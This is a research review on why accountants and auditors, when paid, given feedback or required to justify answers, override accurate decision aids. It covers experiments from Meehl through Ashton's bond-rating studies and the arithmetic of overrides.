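# Why motivated accountants and auditors override accurate decision aids

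## Decision aids in auditing and the cost of overriding an accurate one

Auditors examine a company's accounts and report whether investors and lenders can rely on them. Some of that work is plain checking, but much of the rest requires judgment about things nobody can look up, such as how likely it is that managers have falsified the figures, how many items of stock to test, and whether the client will still be trading in a year. Credit analysts make a similar judgment when they assess how safe a company's bonds are. Researchers have often asked auditors to make that judgment in experiments, because they can score the answers against the rating agencies' published ratings.

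Firms and researchers have built decision aids for all of these judgments, and on some of them the aid alone is right more often than the person using it. From the mid-1980s on, experimenters found that paying people for accuracy, giving them feedback, or making them explain their answers tended to improve their judgment when they worked alone but to worsen it when they had a reliable aid, because they departed from the aid more often. How much this matters, for auditors or for people who now work with accurate AI tools, depends on what counts as relying on an aid and on the consequences of departing from it.

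### Tasks and aids

Hayes (2006), in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision to Use*, a dissertation on aids for judging fraud risk, defines a decision aid, following Rohrmann (1986), as "any explicit procedure for the generation, evaluation and selection of alternatives" intended for practical, repeated use. This definition covers both one-page checklists and computer systems. Hayes separates simple aids from intelligent ones. Simple aids give a task structure, and include checklists, lists of audit steps, and scoring formulas that multiply each piece of evidence by a weight and add up the results. Intelligent aids, mainly expert systems, are programs designed to make up for what the user lacks, usually experience.

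Fraud risk assessment has the widest range of decision aids. The simplest is a questionnaire of red flags, such as heavy pressure on executives to meet budgets. Pincus found in 1989 that auditors with such a questionnaire gathered warning signs more completely and uniformly than those without one. In 1997, Eining and colleagues tested three aids on 93 auditors: a checklist with no rule for combining its items, a statistical model, and an expert system that led the user through a dialogue. Auditors with the expert system distinguished best between high and low fraud risk, followed by those with the statistical model, then those with the checklist or no aid.

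Davis gave 206 auditors either a statistical model or a checklist with a scoring rule to help them judge whether a client would survive (the going-concern judgment). Auditors given the model appeared to ignore it, while those given the checklist, whose rule they could easily verify, relied on it in part.

In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) group today's AI systems with the expert systems of the 1990s because both serve to distribute scarce expertise, although they work quite differently inside.

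In all these cases the auditor receives a recommendation and then decides. Hayes notes that the profession's code of conduct forbids auditors to subordinate their judgment to others, and he applies this to an aid's output. Judgment is aided if the auditor sees that output and unaided otherwise. Reliance is how far the user's final answer follows the aid's, and an override is a final answer that differs from the aid's. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows the aid where it is more likely than the user to be right and overrides it otherwise.

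### Why formulas often beat experts

The case for relying on formulas is older than the audit research. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in a 1954 book. In a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a count of 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, rely on a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl of nearly a hundred field studies, in which experts in law, medicine, graduate admissions and psychiatry predicted worse than simple formulas based on a few observable quantities.

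Decision aids can outperform auditors partly because they are consistent. A formula applies the same weights to every case, even after a long day or a vivid recent failure. Weights fitted to past outcomes also reflect what predicted those outcomes, which may differ from what seemed important at the time. People are often good at identifying the facts that matter but poor at combining them. Hackenbrack found in 1992 that irrelevant information made auditors' fraud assessments less extreme, as if it had diluted the relevant evidence. Extra attention does not necessarily solve this. Zimbelman found that when a new standard required auditors to assess fraud risk separately, they spent longer reading the warning signs but budgeted more hours for fraudulent and honest clients alike. Fraud is also rare, so auditors get few chances to learn from their mistakes about it.

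The formula's advantage holds for cases that resemble the ones it was built from. Meehl's standard exception was a man whose weekly trip to the cinema a formula predicts well until he breaks his leg. Change can also make an aid inaccurate more slowly. In *An Examination of Decision Aid Reliance in a Dynamic Environment*, a dissertation on predicting factory overhead costs, the system's recommendations became inaccurate as the experiment went on. People sometimes trust an aid blindly, as Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997) showed in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior* with a tax worksheet that left out relevant features of the task. Studies of accurate aids more often find that users do better than they would alone but worse than the aid. Peterson and Pitz asked 20 business students to predict how many games baseball teams had won. Those who saw a statistical model's predictions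 did better than those who did not, but worse than the model.

### Incentives, feedback and justification

Accounting researchers have studied three ways of making people try harder or take more care, all named in the subtitle of *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (Ashton, 1990). A performance-contingent incentive is pay that depends on how accurate a person's answers are. If only the best performers in a group win a prize, it is a tournament incentive. Outcome feedback means telling people whether their earlier answers were right. A justification requirement means having to explain an answer to someone else, usually in writing. Auditors ordinarily face all three at work, since their pay and promotion depend on performance, a client's failure can reveal a mistake, and reviewers question their files.

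Performance-based pay does not reliably improve performance. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied it and most often found no change in average performance. Incentives helped most often in judgment and decision tasks where more effort improves performance. In one such experiment, Libby and Lipe asked people to remember 28 internal controls, the safeguards a company builds into its bookkeeping. People paid for performance recalled 12.0 controls, against 9.8 for those paid a flat fee, but were barely better at recognising the controls on a list (16.3 against 15.8). The few tasks in which incentives hurt performance were also judgment and decision tasks, though Camerer and Hogarth warn that many of those studies used methods that are open to dispute. Their sample of experiments was not random. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) also describe the results of accounting experiments on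 incentives as mixed.

Camerer and Hogarth think extra effort can backfire in some tasks, including those where a good formula is available. The formula already predicts well with little work, so people who try harder can only add to it or replace it. Ashton's study of auditors predicting bond ratings fits this account. Each pressure improved the auditors' unaided judgment but lowered their accuracy when they had a formula to consult.

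### How researchers measure reliance

Parkes (2012), in *Persuasive Decision Support*, treats physically using an aid as necessary but not sufficient for relying on it, because reliance also depends on how much the output influences the decision. Three measures of reliance are common, and they can give different results for the same person.

The simplest measure of reliance on a decision aid is agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the aid's. *(De)Noise* (2024), a paper on inconsistency between human decision-makers, lists more specific measures, such as how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, or advice that points in one direction. In bail cases, for example, people follow advice to grant bail more readily than advice to deny it. Agreement is a flawed measure because people can match an aid by chance. If a task has two possible answers, the aid is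 right 70% of the time, the user alone is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right in 42% of cases and both wrong in 12%. A user who never looks at the aid will therefore still match it 54% of the time.

Researchers can measure an aid's influence by recording the user's answer before and after they see its output. An auditor who puts the chance of fraud at 20%, reads 60% on the aid and settles on 30% has moved a quarter of the way toward the aid. This isolates the aid's influence better than checking whether the final answer agrees with the aid, though committing to a first answer may make people less willing to change it.

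Accuracy measures overriding only indirectly. If the aid alone would score 70 and the user with the aid scores 62, overrides lowered the score by 8 points. The client and the public care about accuracy, but a middling score could come from a few bad overrides or from many overrides of mixed quality.

None of the three works well if the user can tamper with the aid. Kachelmeier and Messier had 152 auditors choose a sample size for testing supplies inventory, some of them with a formula from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Comparing the groups suggested that auditors with the formula worked backwards, picking a sample size they liked and then choosing inputs that produced it. Agreement would then look perfect even though the aid had not influenced the decision.

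Hayes describes four levels of reliance that Brown and Jones distinguished in 1998. Under complete reliance, the user accepts the aid's answer. Under partial reliance, the user treats the aid as a tie-breaker or as a starting point to adjust from. Under zero reliance, the user ignores the aid, and under negative reliance, the user tries to outsmart it. Brown and Jones also tested some influences on reliance with 116 students, who had to choose a computer system for a client. Revealing the aid's method made no difference, but a more complex task reduced reliance.

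### The arithmetic of an override

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a client will survive the year. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy over all cases, *d* the share of cases in which the user overrides it, and *r* the aid's accuracy on those cases alone. A user who always follows the aid scores *a*. Each override of a right answer loses a case. Each override of a wrong answer gains one, since with two answers the opposite of wrong is right. So the user loses *d* × *r* and gains *d* × (1 − *r*), which gives

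Accuracy = *a* − *d*(2*r* − 1)

Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 cases, and the user overrides it in 20. If the aid is right in 70% of those 20 as well, the user loses 14 correct answers, corrects 6 wrong ones and scores 62. If the aid had been right in only 8 of the 20, the user would have scored 74. Overriding breaks even when the aid is right in half of the overridden cases (*r* = 50%), whatever its overall accuracy.

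That threshold gets harder to meet as aids improve. If a user cannot tell the aid's good answers from its bad ones, the aid's accuracy on the overridden cases (*r*) will, on average, equal its overall accuracy (*a*). Twenty such overrides in 100 cases lower accuracy by 8 points with a 70% aid and 18 points with a 95% aid. Overriding improves accuracy only if the user's override rate for wrong answers is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate for right answers, which is 2.3 times for the 70% aid and 19 times for the 95% aid.

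Disagreement by itself is poor evidence that the aid is wrong. With the independent 60% user and 70% aid from before, the two disagree in 46 cases out of 100, and the aid is right in 28 of those, or 61%. A user who overrides the aid at every disagreement is right 60% of the time, the same as without it.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reach a lower figure by accounting for the time it takes to weigh advice. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user 60%. The user considers the advice and accepts it half the time, but cannot tell good advice from bad. This leaves less time to solve the problems where the user rejects the advice, so accuracy on those falls to 40%. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55%, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone. The 40% is assumed, not measured.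 A rejection in their model also differs slightly from an override, because a user who solves the problem afresh may arrive at the aid's answer. Even with these qualifications, users who cannot spot the aid's errors do worse by considering each recommendation on its merits than by always accepting it.

Lehner and colleagues also calculated how much users would gain from being able to tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. If users accept 70% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than working unaided but worse than the aid alone. Accuracy is higher if users can tell 70% of the time, without taking extra time, whether they would get a problem right, and consult the aid only when they expect to fail. The user and the aid together then score 74.2%, more than either alone. This is the best argument for leaving people some discretion,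 but it assumes that the user's successes are independent of the aid's. Lehner and colleagues expected some overlap, since the user and the algorithm presumably draw on the same knowledge. In auditing, both often rely on the same financial statements.

With more than two answers, an override can be wrong even when the aid is wrong. If a bond could belong to any of four rating classes and the aid has picked the wrong one, the user still has to find the right one among the other three. Write *q* for the chance of doing so. Then

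Accuracy = *a* − *d* × *r* + *d*(1 − *r*)*q*

and overriding pays only where *r* is below *q*/(1 + *q*). If the user's replacement is right half the time, the aid's accuracy on those cases has to be under one third. If the user merely guesses among the remaining three classes, it has to be under one quarter. For the 70% aid and 20 overrides in 100 cases, the user's score comes out as follows.

| Aid's accuracy on the cases the user overrides | Two answers | Four answers, replacement right half the time | Four answers, replacement a guess |
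|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 | 59 | 58 |
| 50% | 70 | 65 | 63 |
| 40% | 74 | 68 | 66 |
| 25% | 80 | 72.5 | 70 |
| 10% | 86 | 77 | 74 |

A user who correctly senses that the aid is more likely wrong than right, say with *r* at 40%, gains 4 points by overriding it in the two-answer task but loses 2 or more in the four-answer task. Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case of an aid that solves every problem its user could solve. Overriding this aid can at best replace one wrong answer with another.

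Rating classes are also ordered, so missing by one class is less serious than missing by several. Lehner and colleagues thought their analysis would change little if answers were better or worse rather than right or wrong. For bond ratings, the effects probably keep the same direction but differ in size. Moving a correct rating by one class does limited damage, while moving an incorrect rating the wrong way makes the error larger.

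## The 1986 student experiments on abandoning a reliable formula

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) was an early test of how pay affects people who have an accurate formula. It used the same kind of two-answer task as the arithmetic above. Students saw the grades of 20 other students and predicted whether each had won honours. They also had a simple formula for making the prediction from the grades. According to Camerer and Hogarth, the experimenters told them that the formula was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat.

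Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), who checked the design with Arkes, report in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* that the experimenters simulated the data so that any information left out of the formula was random. An auditor or an admissions officer may know something that a formula omits, but these students could not expect to beat the formula by using other information. Their best strategy was to accept all 20 predictions and expect about 14 to be right.

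Some students earned nothing for accuracy, some earned 10 cents for each right answer, and some competed for a prize that went to the best performer among 16. Camerer and Hogarth's table lists the payments in 1997 dollars, as 14 cents and $6.99, so the prize was worth about $5 at the time.

The experimenters also varied what they told students about the formula. According to Neumann and colleagues, some students heard that it predicts better than a person's own judgment, some that it predicts worse, and some that the two are about equally good. Only some students learned whether their predictions had been right.

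The table below gives the results as the two later papers report them. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from the text of Camerer and Hogarth's review and the second from the review's own table.

| Condition | Use of the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for accuracy | Generally followed it | 66% or 70% |
| 10 cents per right answer | Lower than without pay | 63% or 64% |
| Prize for the best of 16 | Lower than without pay | 66% (table only) |
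| Told that the formula beats personal judgment | Higher than in the other two versions | Higher than in the other two versions |
| Outcome feedback | Lower than without feedback | Lower than without feedback |

Neumann and colleagues note that paid students did worse than unpaid ones even when students were told that the formula was better, so underrating the formula does not fully explain why students departed from it.

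Only students who got feedback saw the formula's misses, which helps explain why feedback did harm. A formula that is right 70% of the time is wrong about six times in 20. Students might have learned from the misses in a task with learnable patterns, but here the misses were noise, and anyone who changed strategy because of them could only expect to do worse.

### How large the loss was

Camerer and Hogarth's review gives two sets of figures, both showing worse performance with pay, but by different amounts. In the text, performance is 3 percentage points lower with pay (63% against 66%). In the table, it is 6 points lower with pay per answer and 4 points lower with a prize (64% and 66% against 70%). The review does not explain the difference, but the table's figures are labeled "control group", so they may describe one group of students who received no special instructions, while the text's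 figures may average over several groups. The safest summary is a loss of between 3 and 6 points.

Either way, the loss per student was small. Over 20 predictions, 3 points is 0.6 of a right answer and 6 points is 1.2, or 6 to 12 cents at 10 cents an answer. The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how often students overrode the formula, because in the simulated data an override based on irrelevant information would be wrong 70% of the time. A score of 66% implies about two overrides in 20, and 63% implies three or four. The table's figures imply almost none without pay, three with pay per answer and two with the prize. The true numbers would be higher if students overrode the formula mostly on borderline grades, where it was presumably less reliable. If it was right on only 60% of the cases they overrode, they must have overridden it twice as often to lose as much.

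"Abandoned the formula", Camerer and Hogarth's description of what the paid students tended to do, is probably too strong for the average student. An average of three overrides could come from a few students who ignored the formula and many who always followed it, but most of the paid students' answers probably still matched the formula's.

A difference of this size could also arise by chance in a small experiment. If each prediction is an independent guess with a 65% chance of being right, one student's score over 20 predictions has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An experiment would then need about 200 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference at the usual 5% level, and about 50 per group to detect a 6-point difference. Fewer may be enough in practice, because students who mostly follow the same formula on the same cases get similar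 scores. Camerer and Hogarth report no significance test for this experiment, though they do for several others in the same table. Confidence in the result should therefore depend more on whether other experiments found the same thing than on the 3- or 6-point difference.

The two kinds of pay also created different incentives. Pay per answer rewards following the formula, since each departure has a 70% chance of losing 10 cents and a 30% chance of gaining 10, for an average loss of 4 cents. A prize for the best performer can reward departing from it. If all 16 competitors follow the formula on the same cases, they tie, and each can expect a sixteenth of the prize. A student who overrides one prediction while the others follow the formula has a 30% chance of finishing one answer ahead and winning outright. Overriding therefore improves the student's chance of winning even though it lowers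 expected accuracy. Camerer and Hogarth note that tournaments should encourage risk-taking in general, but add that nobody had tested this very carefully. The lower accuracy of the students competing for the prize may therefore reflect a sensible strategy, so the group paid per answer provides the cleaner evidence that motivation itself worsened people's decisions.

Camerer and Hogarth interpret the paid students' departures as extra effort, but they acknowledge that the experimenters did not measure effort directly.

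### Knowledge and confidence

The second experiment compared how people who knew more and people who knew less about the subject matter used a rule. Knowledge might help people recognise the cases in which the rule fails, or it might only make them more willing to override it. Later authors cite the 1986 work for the second possibility. Hayes summarises both experiments by saying that students were reluctant to accept the aid's output because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Neumann and colleagues cite the paper when they suggest that experience may have made decision makers overconfident, which would make them harder to persuade with evidence about rules.

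Overconfidence may well explain the departures, but neither summary separates it from the other effects of knowledge. People who know a subject well may also enjoy using their knowledge, or expect others to think less of them for deferring to a formula. They may also have information that the rule lacks, though the first experiment's design ruled this out.

People's own ratings of how much they follow a rule are also a rough guide to what they do, so the accuracy figures from 1986 deserve more weight. Neumann and colleagues based a scale on the 1986 study, asking participants to rate their use of the rule from 1 (never) to 7 (always). They also measured how far each participant's predictions were from the rule's. The two measures correlated only moderately, at −0.40 in the first session and −0.48 in the second. The correlation is negative because people who use a rule more end up closer to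 it.

### Later tests of the same effects

The closest thing to a replication is Neumann and colleagues' own experiment, which did not reproduce the effect of pay. They analysed data from 171 people, about two-thirds of them students, who predicted the first-year grades of 20 real applicants to a Dutch psychology degree and those of another 20 a month later. For each applicant, participants saw the school grades, an admission test score, a personal statement and the prediction of a rule based on the grades and test score. The rule explained about a quarter of the variation in first-year grades. Personal statements predict grades very poorly, but the researchers included them because universities commonly use them in admissions.

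The design varied pay and education. Some participants could earn up to €5, with 12.5 cents for each prediction within half a grade point of the actual grade and less for larger misses. Some participants watched a ten-minute video that explained why rules predict better than people and why adjusting a rule's predictions usually makes them worse. Everyone saw each applicant's actual grade after predicting it.

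Neumann and colleagues expected pay to push people away from the rule unless they had seen the video. Instead, paid participants stayed slightly closer to the rule overall (p = 0.041), and the effect did not clearly depend on the video. Among people who had not seen it, pay made no visible difference to accuracy. The correlation between their predictions and the real grades was 0.19 lower than the rule's whether they were paid or not. The researchers say they have no reasonable explanation for the result. They speculate that confident people respond to incentives by adding their own judgment, while less confident people are glad to rely on a rule, but they warn against reading too much into it.

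The two experiments differ in ways that could affect their results. The 1986 students received a formula, while the Dutch participants saw a formula's prediction for every applicant, so following it took almost no effort. All the Dutch participants also received feedback, which the 1986 study had found to reduce rule use. If feedback had already reduced rule use among the unpaid participants, pay had less room to reduce it further. The Dutch experiment used real data, though, so it was closer to actual prediction work. With a p-value of 0.041 and a small effect, it is weak evidence that pay helps, but it does count against the idea that small payments reliably reduce rule use.

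The 1986 finding about information held up better. People who had watched the video deviated less from the rule than the others did, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation in the first session and 0.4 a month later. They were also more accurate in the first session, but that advantage had largely disappeared by the second. No group matched the rule's accuracy. The group that had both the video and the pay came closest, with a shortfall of 0.10.

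Evidence on feedback is mixed. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Use of Decision Aids*, had people make 20 hiring decisions with an optional formula and varied whether they learned the accuracy of their own predictions, the formula's predictions, or both. Feedback had no significant effect on use of the formula. Jackson, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Factors Influencing Use of a Decision*, also studied hiring and found that people relied more on an aid over successive decisions when it drew on highly valid information. Yet Neumann and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that outcome feedback reduces rule use. They found no sign that their own participants learned to follow the rule more over the 20 predictions. The harm from feedback in 1986 may depend on how often the aid visibly fails, but none of these experiments tests that separately.

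In older guessing experiments, by contrast, Camerer and Hogarth report that higher pay moved people toward the best strategy. In some of these experiments, participants bet over many trials on which of two lights would come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, the best strategy is always to bet on red, just as the best strategy in the honours task was always to follow the formula, but people tend to spread their bets. In a 1964 experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews, the share of bets on the likelier light rose from 70% without pay to 77% with a reward for right answers and 93% with higher stakes. In a 1969 experiment by Castellan, where the likelier event came up 77.5% of the time, a tenfold increase in pay raised the share from 83% to 87%.

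So pay does not generally make people worse at sticking to a simple strategy that is often wrong. Camerer and Hogarth think that people vary their bets on the lights partly to relieve boredom, and that money makes them put up with the boredom. Unlike the lights, the honours task gave people something to reason about, because they could form a theory about each student from the grades. The extra motivation may have led them to put more effort into interpreting those grades.

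The payments in 1986 were tiny, but larger ones might have made little difference. Camerer and Hogarth found in their review that introducing a small performance payment changed behaviour more often than multiplying an existing payment by 2, 4 or 20. However, they also stress that laboratory experiments show only short-run effects, before people have had time to build up skill.

A more important limitation is that the participants were students, who had no professional reputation to protect and did not have to answer to anyone if a prediction failed. Paid students are not the only people who depart from rules. In *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, 157 people underestimated a simple but powerful rule in the base condition and did far worse than it. But pay could have a larger or smaller effect on people who make such judgments for a living. Neumann and colleagues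 recommend testing professionals in high-stakes selection, with stronger incentives such as holding them accountable for their decisions or requiring them to work with the people they hire.

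## Experiments with auditors rating bonds, 1990 and 1992

Four years after the honours experiment, Ashton ran a similar test on auditors. He raised the prize from about $5 to about $100 and applied each kind of pressure to auditors with and without a formula. The second change matters more, because if pressure lowers accuracy only among people with a formula, the harm probably comes from how they treat the formula rather than from nerves or pressure itself.

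### The task, the aid and the groups

The auditors predicted each company's bond rating, choosing from four categories. They used three numerical measures of the company's financial performance, and their score was the number of ratings they predicted correctly.

Camerer and Hogarth's review lists the scores as counts without stating the number of bonds, so readers can compare the groups but can't convert the scores into percentages. Guessing at random among four categories gets a quarter of the answers right on average, so a score of 5 would be twice what guessing would get on 10 bonds, but no better than guessing on 20.

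The aid produced a bond rating score for each company. Hayes classes it as a simple mechanical model that auditors used without a computer. Following it probably took more work than the Dutch admissions rule. Unless the aid came with cut-offs, auditors also had to decide which scores matched each rating.

The auditors had little basis for overriding the formula. They saw only three numbers per company, and they did not talk to management or know its plans. Auditors also do not normally rate bonds, though they read financial ratios all the time.

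Camerer and Hogarth's numbering of the groups is consistent with a design of eight. Four groups would have worked without the formula: one under no special pressure, one competing for a prize, one receiving feedback and one writing justifications. The other four would have had the formula under the same conditions.

The incentive was a tournament in which the top 2 of 51 auditors each won about $100 ($120.96 in 1997 dollars). That averages about $4 per auditor, which is more than the 1986 students could expect but small next to an auditor's pay.

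### Auditors working alone

Unaided auditors got more ratings right under each of the three pressures. Those under no pressure averaged 4.64 correct ratings, compared with 5.58 for those competing for the prize, 5.55 for those receiving feedback and 5.31 for those who had to justify their ratings in writing.

In Camerer and Hogarth's table, the prize had as much effect as feedback, apparently in a group that received no feedback. Yet they find it hard to imagine that incentives would have much effect without feedback on earlier decisions. The auditors must already have known something useful about how to read the three measures, and the prize led them to apply it.

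That fits Bonner and Sprinkle's argument that extra effort improves performance only in people with enough skill for the task. They cite a 1990 experiment by Awasthi and Pratt in which people solved judgment problems for a fixed sum or for about $2 per right answer. Everyone worked longer when paid by results, but only those who scored high on a test of perceptual skill did better. Camerer and Hogarth report that the error rate in that subgroup fell from 44% to 21%, compared with a fall from 46% to 41% overall. Ashton's unaided auditors evidently had enough skill for extra effort to help.

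Bonner and Sprinkle also warn that a tournament can make people give up if they think they have little chance of winning. That could have happened here, since only 2 of the 51 auditors could win. If many had given up, though, their scores should have fallen and spread out. Instead the average rose, and the variance, which measures how far individual scores lie from the group's average, halved from 3.57 to 1.74. Camerer and Hogarth regard this narrowing as a common effect of incentives. People who would otherwise answer carelessly start to pay attention, and the very low scores disappear.

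### The prize and the formula together

The first two columns of figures below come from Camerer and Hogarth. The last two are estimates from those figures, assuming that scores in each group roughly followed a bell curve.

| Group | Average correct ratings | Variance | Estimated share with 4 or fewer | Estimated share with 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, no prize | 4.64 | 3.57 | 47% | 2% |
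| No aid, prize | 5.58 | 1.74 | 21% | 1% |
| Aid, no prize | 6.38 | 1.85 | 8% | 6% |
| Aid, prize | 6.04 | 3.35 | 20% | 9% |

Without the prize, the formula raised the average number of correct ratings by 1.74, nearly twice as much as the prize did on its own. With the prize, the formula raised the average by only 0.46, about a quarter as much.

Under incentives, the aid's advantage fell by 1.28 correct ratings, 0.94 because unaided auditors did better and only 0.34 because aided auditors did worse. A firm that measured only the gap between aided and unaided staff might blame the drop on people ignoring the aid, when the main cause was that unaided staff had improved.

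The 0.34 looks like harm. An audit firm would have done better by giving its staff the formula (6.38) than by paying them for accuracy (5.58), and adding the prize to the formula would not have helped.

The prize affected the spread of scores more than the average. It raised the variance from 1.85 to 3.35 among auditors with the formula, but lowered it among auditors working alone. On the bell-curve estimate, the share of aided auditors with 4 or fewer correct ratings rose from 8% to 20%, nearly the same as the 21% among unaided auditors competing for the prize. The formula therefore no longer protected the group against very poor scores. The share with 9 or more correct ratings also rose, from 6% to 9%, so some auditors may have gained from departing from the formula. A firm that is held responsible for its worst files would be more concerned about the increase in very poor scores than pleased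 by the increase in very good ones.

A group that always followed the formula correctly would have identical scores and a variance of zero. Even the unpressured auditors had a variance of 1.85, so some of them overrode the formula or misapplied it. Hayes reports that these auditors relied on the aid, which must mean partial reliance, and that reliance fell when Ashton added incentives or a duty to justify their ratings.

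It is much easier to believe that the changes under the prize came from many auditors overriding the formula a little more often than from a few abandoning it and doing very badly. If each auditor made three extra overrides, of which 31% spoiled a right answer, 20% corrected a wrong one and the rest swapped one wrong category for another, the average number of correct ratings would fall by about 0.34 and the variance would rise by about 1.5, as observed. This calculation treats the overrides as independent of one another, and other mixtures would fit too. For a few auditors to have caused the same changes, about 7% of the group would have had to average roughly 1.6 correct ratings, which is worse than blind guessing on any set of seven or more bonds.

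Overriding the aid would also have seemed reasonable to the auditors. On these numbers, an auditor who made three extra overrides would lose about a third of a rating on average and would often break even or come out ahead, so no one could have noticed the loss from their own results.

Neither figure shows whether the auditors should have followed the formula every time, because Camerer and Hogarth's table omits the formula's own score. If the formula alone would have got 8 ratings right, the unpaid auditors lost an average of 1.62 correct ratings by overriding it, and the paid ones lost 1.96. If it would have got only 6 right, both groups beat it, the unpaid by 0.38 and the paid by 0.04, and the prize removed almost all of the benefit of the auditors' own judgment. The first case is more likely, because people using accurate aids usually do worse than the aids alone, as the baseball and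 admissions experiments found. The prize made aided judgment slightly worse on average in either case, but only the first case supports a rule of never overriding the formula.

### How much of the result could be chance

Camerer and Hogarth give no significance tests for the experiment, but their averages and variances allow a rough one if the group sizes can be estimated. Their review lists the same prize, for the top 2 of 51, in both the unaided and the aided comparison. Each prize group had about 25 members if auditors with and without the formula competed in one pool, or 51 if each group had its own competition.

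The table below shows each difference divided by its standard error, assuming the comparison groups were as large as the prize groups. A ratio of about 2 or more, in either direction, would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Difference in correct ratings | 25 per group | 51 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the prize without the aid | +0.94 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Effect of the prize with the aid | −0.34 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
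| Effect of the aid without the prize | +1.74 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Effect of the aid with the prize | +0.46 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gap between the prize's two effects | 1.28 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The evidence is weakest for the most quoted part of the result, that the prize made aided auditors worse. The drop of 0.34 correct ratings could easily be chance at either group size. With 51 auditors per group, the data would be compatible with anything from a loss of one correct rating to a gain of 0.3. Detecting a true drop of 0.34 with 80% probability would take about 350 auditors per group.

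The evidence is stronger that the prize had a different effect with the formula than without it. That difference is right at the threshold for statistical significance with 25 people per group and well past it with 51. The safer reading of the averages is therefore that the prize helped people without the formula get nearly one more rating right, but did not help people with the formula and may have hurt them. By the same standard, it is uncertain whether the formula still helped auditors who were competing for the prize.

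The variances show a similar pattern. With 51 auditors per group, the fall in variance among unaided auditors and the rise among aided ones would each be significant at the 5% level, but with 25 per group neither quite would. The difference between the two changes would be significant at both sizes. Something about having the formula changed how auditors responded to the prize, though the averages alone cannot prove that the response was harmful.

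Any errors in Camerer and Hogarth's table would affect all of these calculations. Camerer compiled the table and a research assistant checked every entry, but its figures for the 1986 experiment differ from those in the review's text.

Other experiments in the same review give the general pattern some support, though none involved an aid. Glucksberg (1962) offered prizes to the fastest solvers of a puzzle. In an easy version, where a visual clue pointed to the answer, the prize raised the number of solutions from 26 to 30 and cut the average time from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. In a hard version, which required an unusual idea, solutions fell from 22 to 16 and the time rose from 7.4 minutes to 11.1. Hogarth and three colleagues (1991) had people predict an outcome from two cues, with pay per point. Pay improved accuracy when the penalties for errors were light and reduced it when they were heavy.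 Incentives can therefore help in one version of a task and hurt in another outside bond ratings too. Camerer and Hogarth still say the studies in which incentives hurt are the ones most in need of replication, and suggest that researchers who want to study incentives start with them.

Their figures for the aided groups cover only the prize. The subtitle of Ashton's paper also applies the word "paradoxical" to the effects of feedback and justification, and Hayes describes weaker reliance with justification too, but neither gives the size of those effects. The calculation for the prize should not be used to estimate them, especially for feedback, which also reveals the formula's mistakes.

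The journal printed a six-page discussion by Heiman immediately after Ashton's paper. Few later authors seem to have used it, since the bibliographic index EconPapers counts 46 works that cite the paper and 4 that cite the discussion.

### Ashton's second experiment

In 1992 Ashton used bond ratings again, this time testing two treatments, requiring auditors to justify their ratings and giving them a mechanical model to consult. According to Hayes, both were associated with improvements in the auditors' accuracy (how often an auditor matched the actual rating), consistency (how similarly the same auditor rated similar cases), and consensus (how often different auditors gave the same company the same rating).

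Audit firms value consistency and consensus for their own sake, since a client's treatment should not depend on which team does the audit. But both are much weaker evidence about a decision aid than accuracy is. Suppose two auditors each follow a formula on 80% of bonds, chosen independently. Both follow it on 64% of the bonds, where they are certain to agree whether or not the formula is accurate, so a poor formula would raise consensus nearly as much as a good one.

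Consistency has a closer connection with accuracy, and it offers a way to see how pressure could help people who work alone yet do nothing for people with a formula. Psychologists who study prediction from several cues often use the lens model, which in a simplified form (leaving out any skill that a weighted sum cannot capture) is

Accuracy = *R* × *G* × *C*

Accuracy here is the correlation between the auditor's ratings and the real ones, with the rating categories treated as numbers. *R* is how well the best possible weighting of the measures predicts the real ratings. *G* is how closely the auditor's weights resemble the best ones, and *C* is how consistently the auditor applies their own weights.

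If *R* is 0.8, *G* is 0.9 and *C* is 0.7 (values invented for illustration), accuracy is 0.50. If having to justify the ratings makes the auditor more careful and raises *C* to 0.85, accuracy rises to 0.61, although the auditor has learned nothing new about bonds. A formula with the best weights has a *G* and a *C* of 1, so its accuracy is 0.8.

An auditor who follows that formula is already perfectly consistent, so more care and effort cannot raise *C*. They cannot raise *R* either, because the auditor has only the three measures to look at. Motivation can only lead the auditor to depart from the formula, which lowers *G* or *C* below 1. An unaided auditor has room to improve both. Real formulas fall short of the best weights, so a skilled user has a little room to improve on them, but the better the formula is, the less effort can add.

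The lens model would explain why a prize has no effect on auditors who have a decision aid, without assuming that they are proud or overconfident. It does not explain why a prize would lead them to abandon a formula that works well for them.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

Both of the 1992 findings, taken separately, had already appeared in the 1990 experiment, which found that justification helped auditors who worked without the formula and that the formula itself helped. The two experiments seem to conflict because justification weakened reliance on the aid in 1990 but improved performance in 1992.

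The experiments' results could conflict only for auditors who had the formula and also had to justify their ratings. Hayes reports the two 1992 improvements separately and does not say how this group did.

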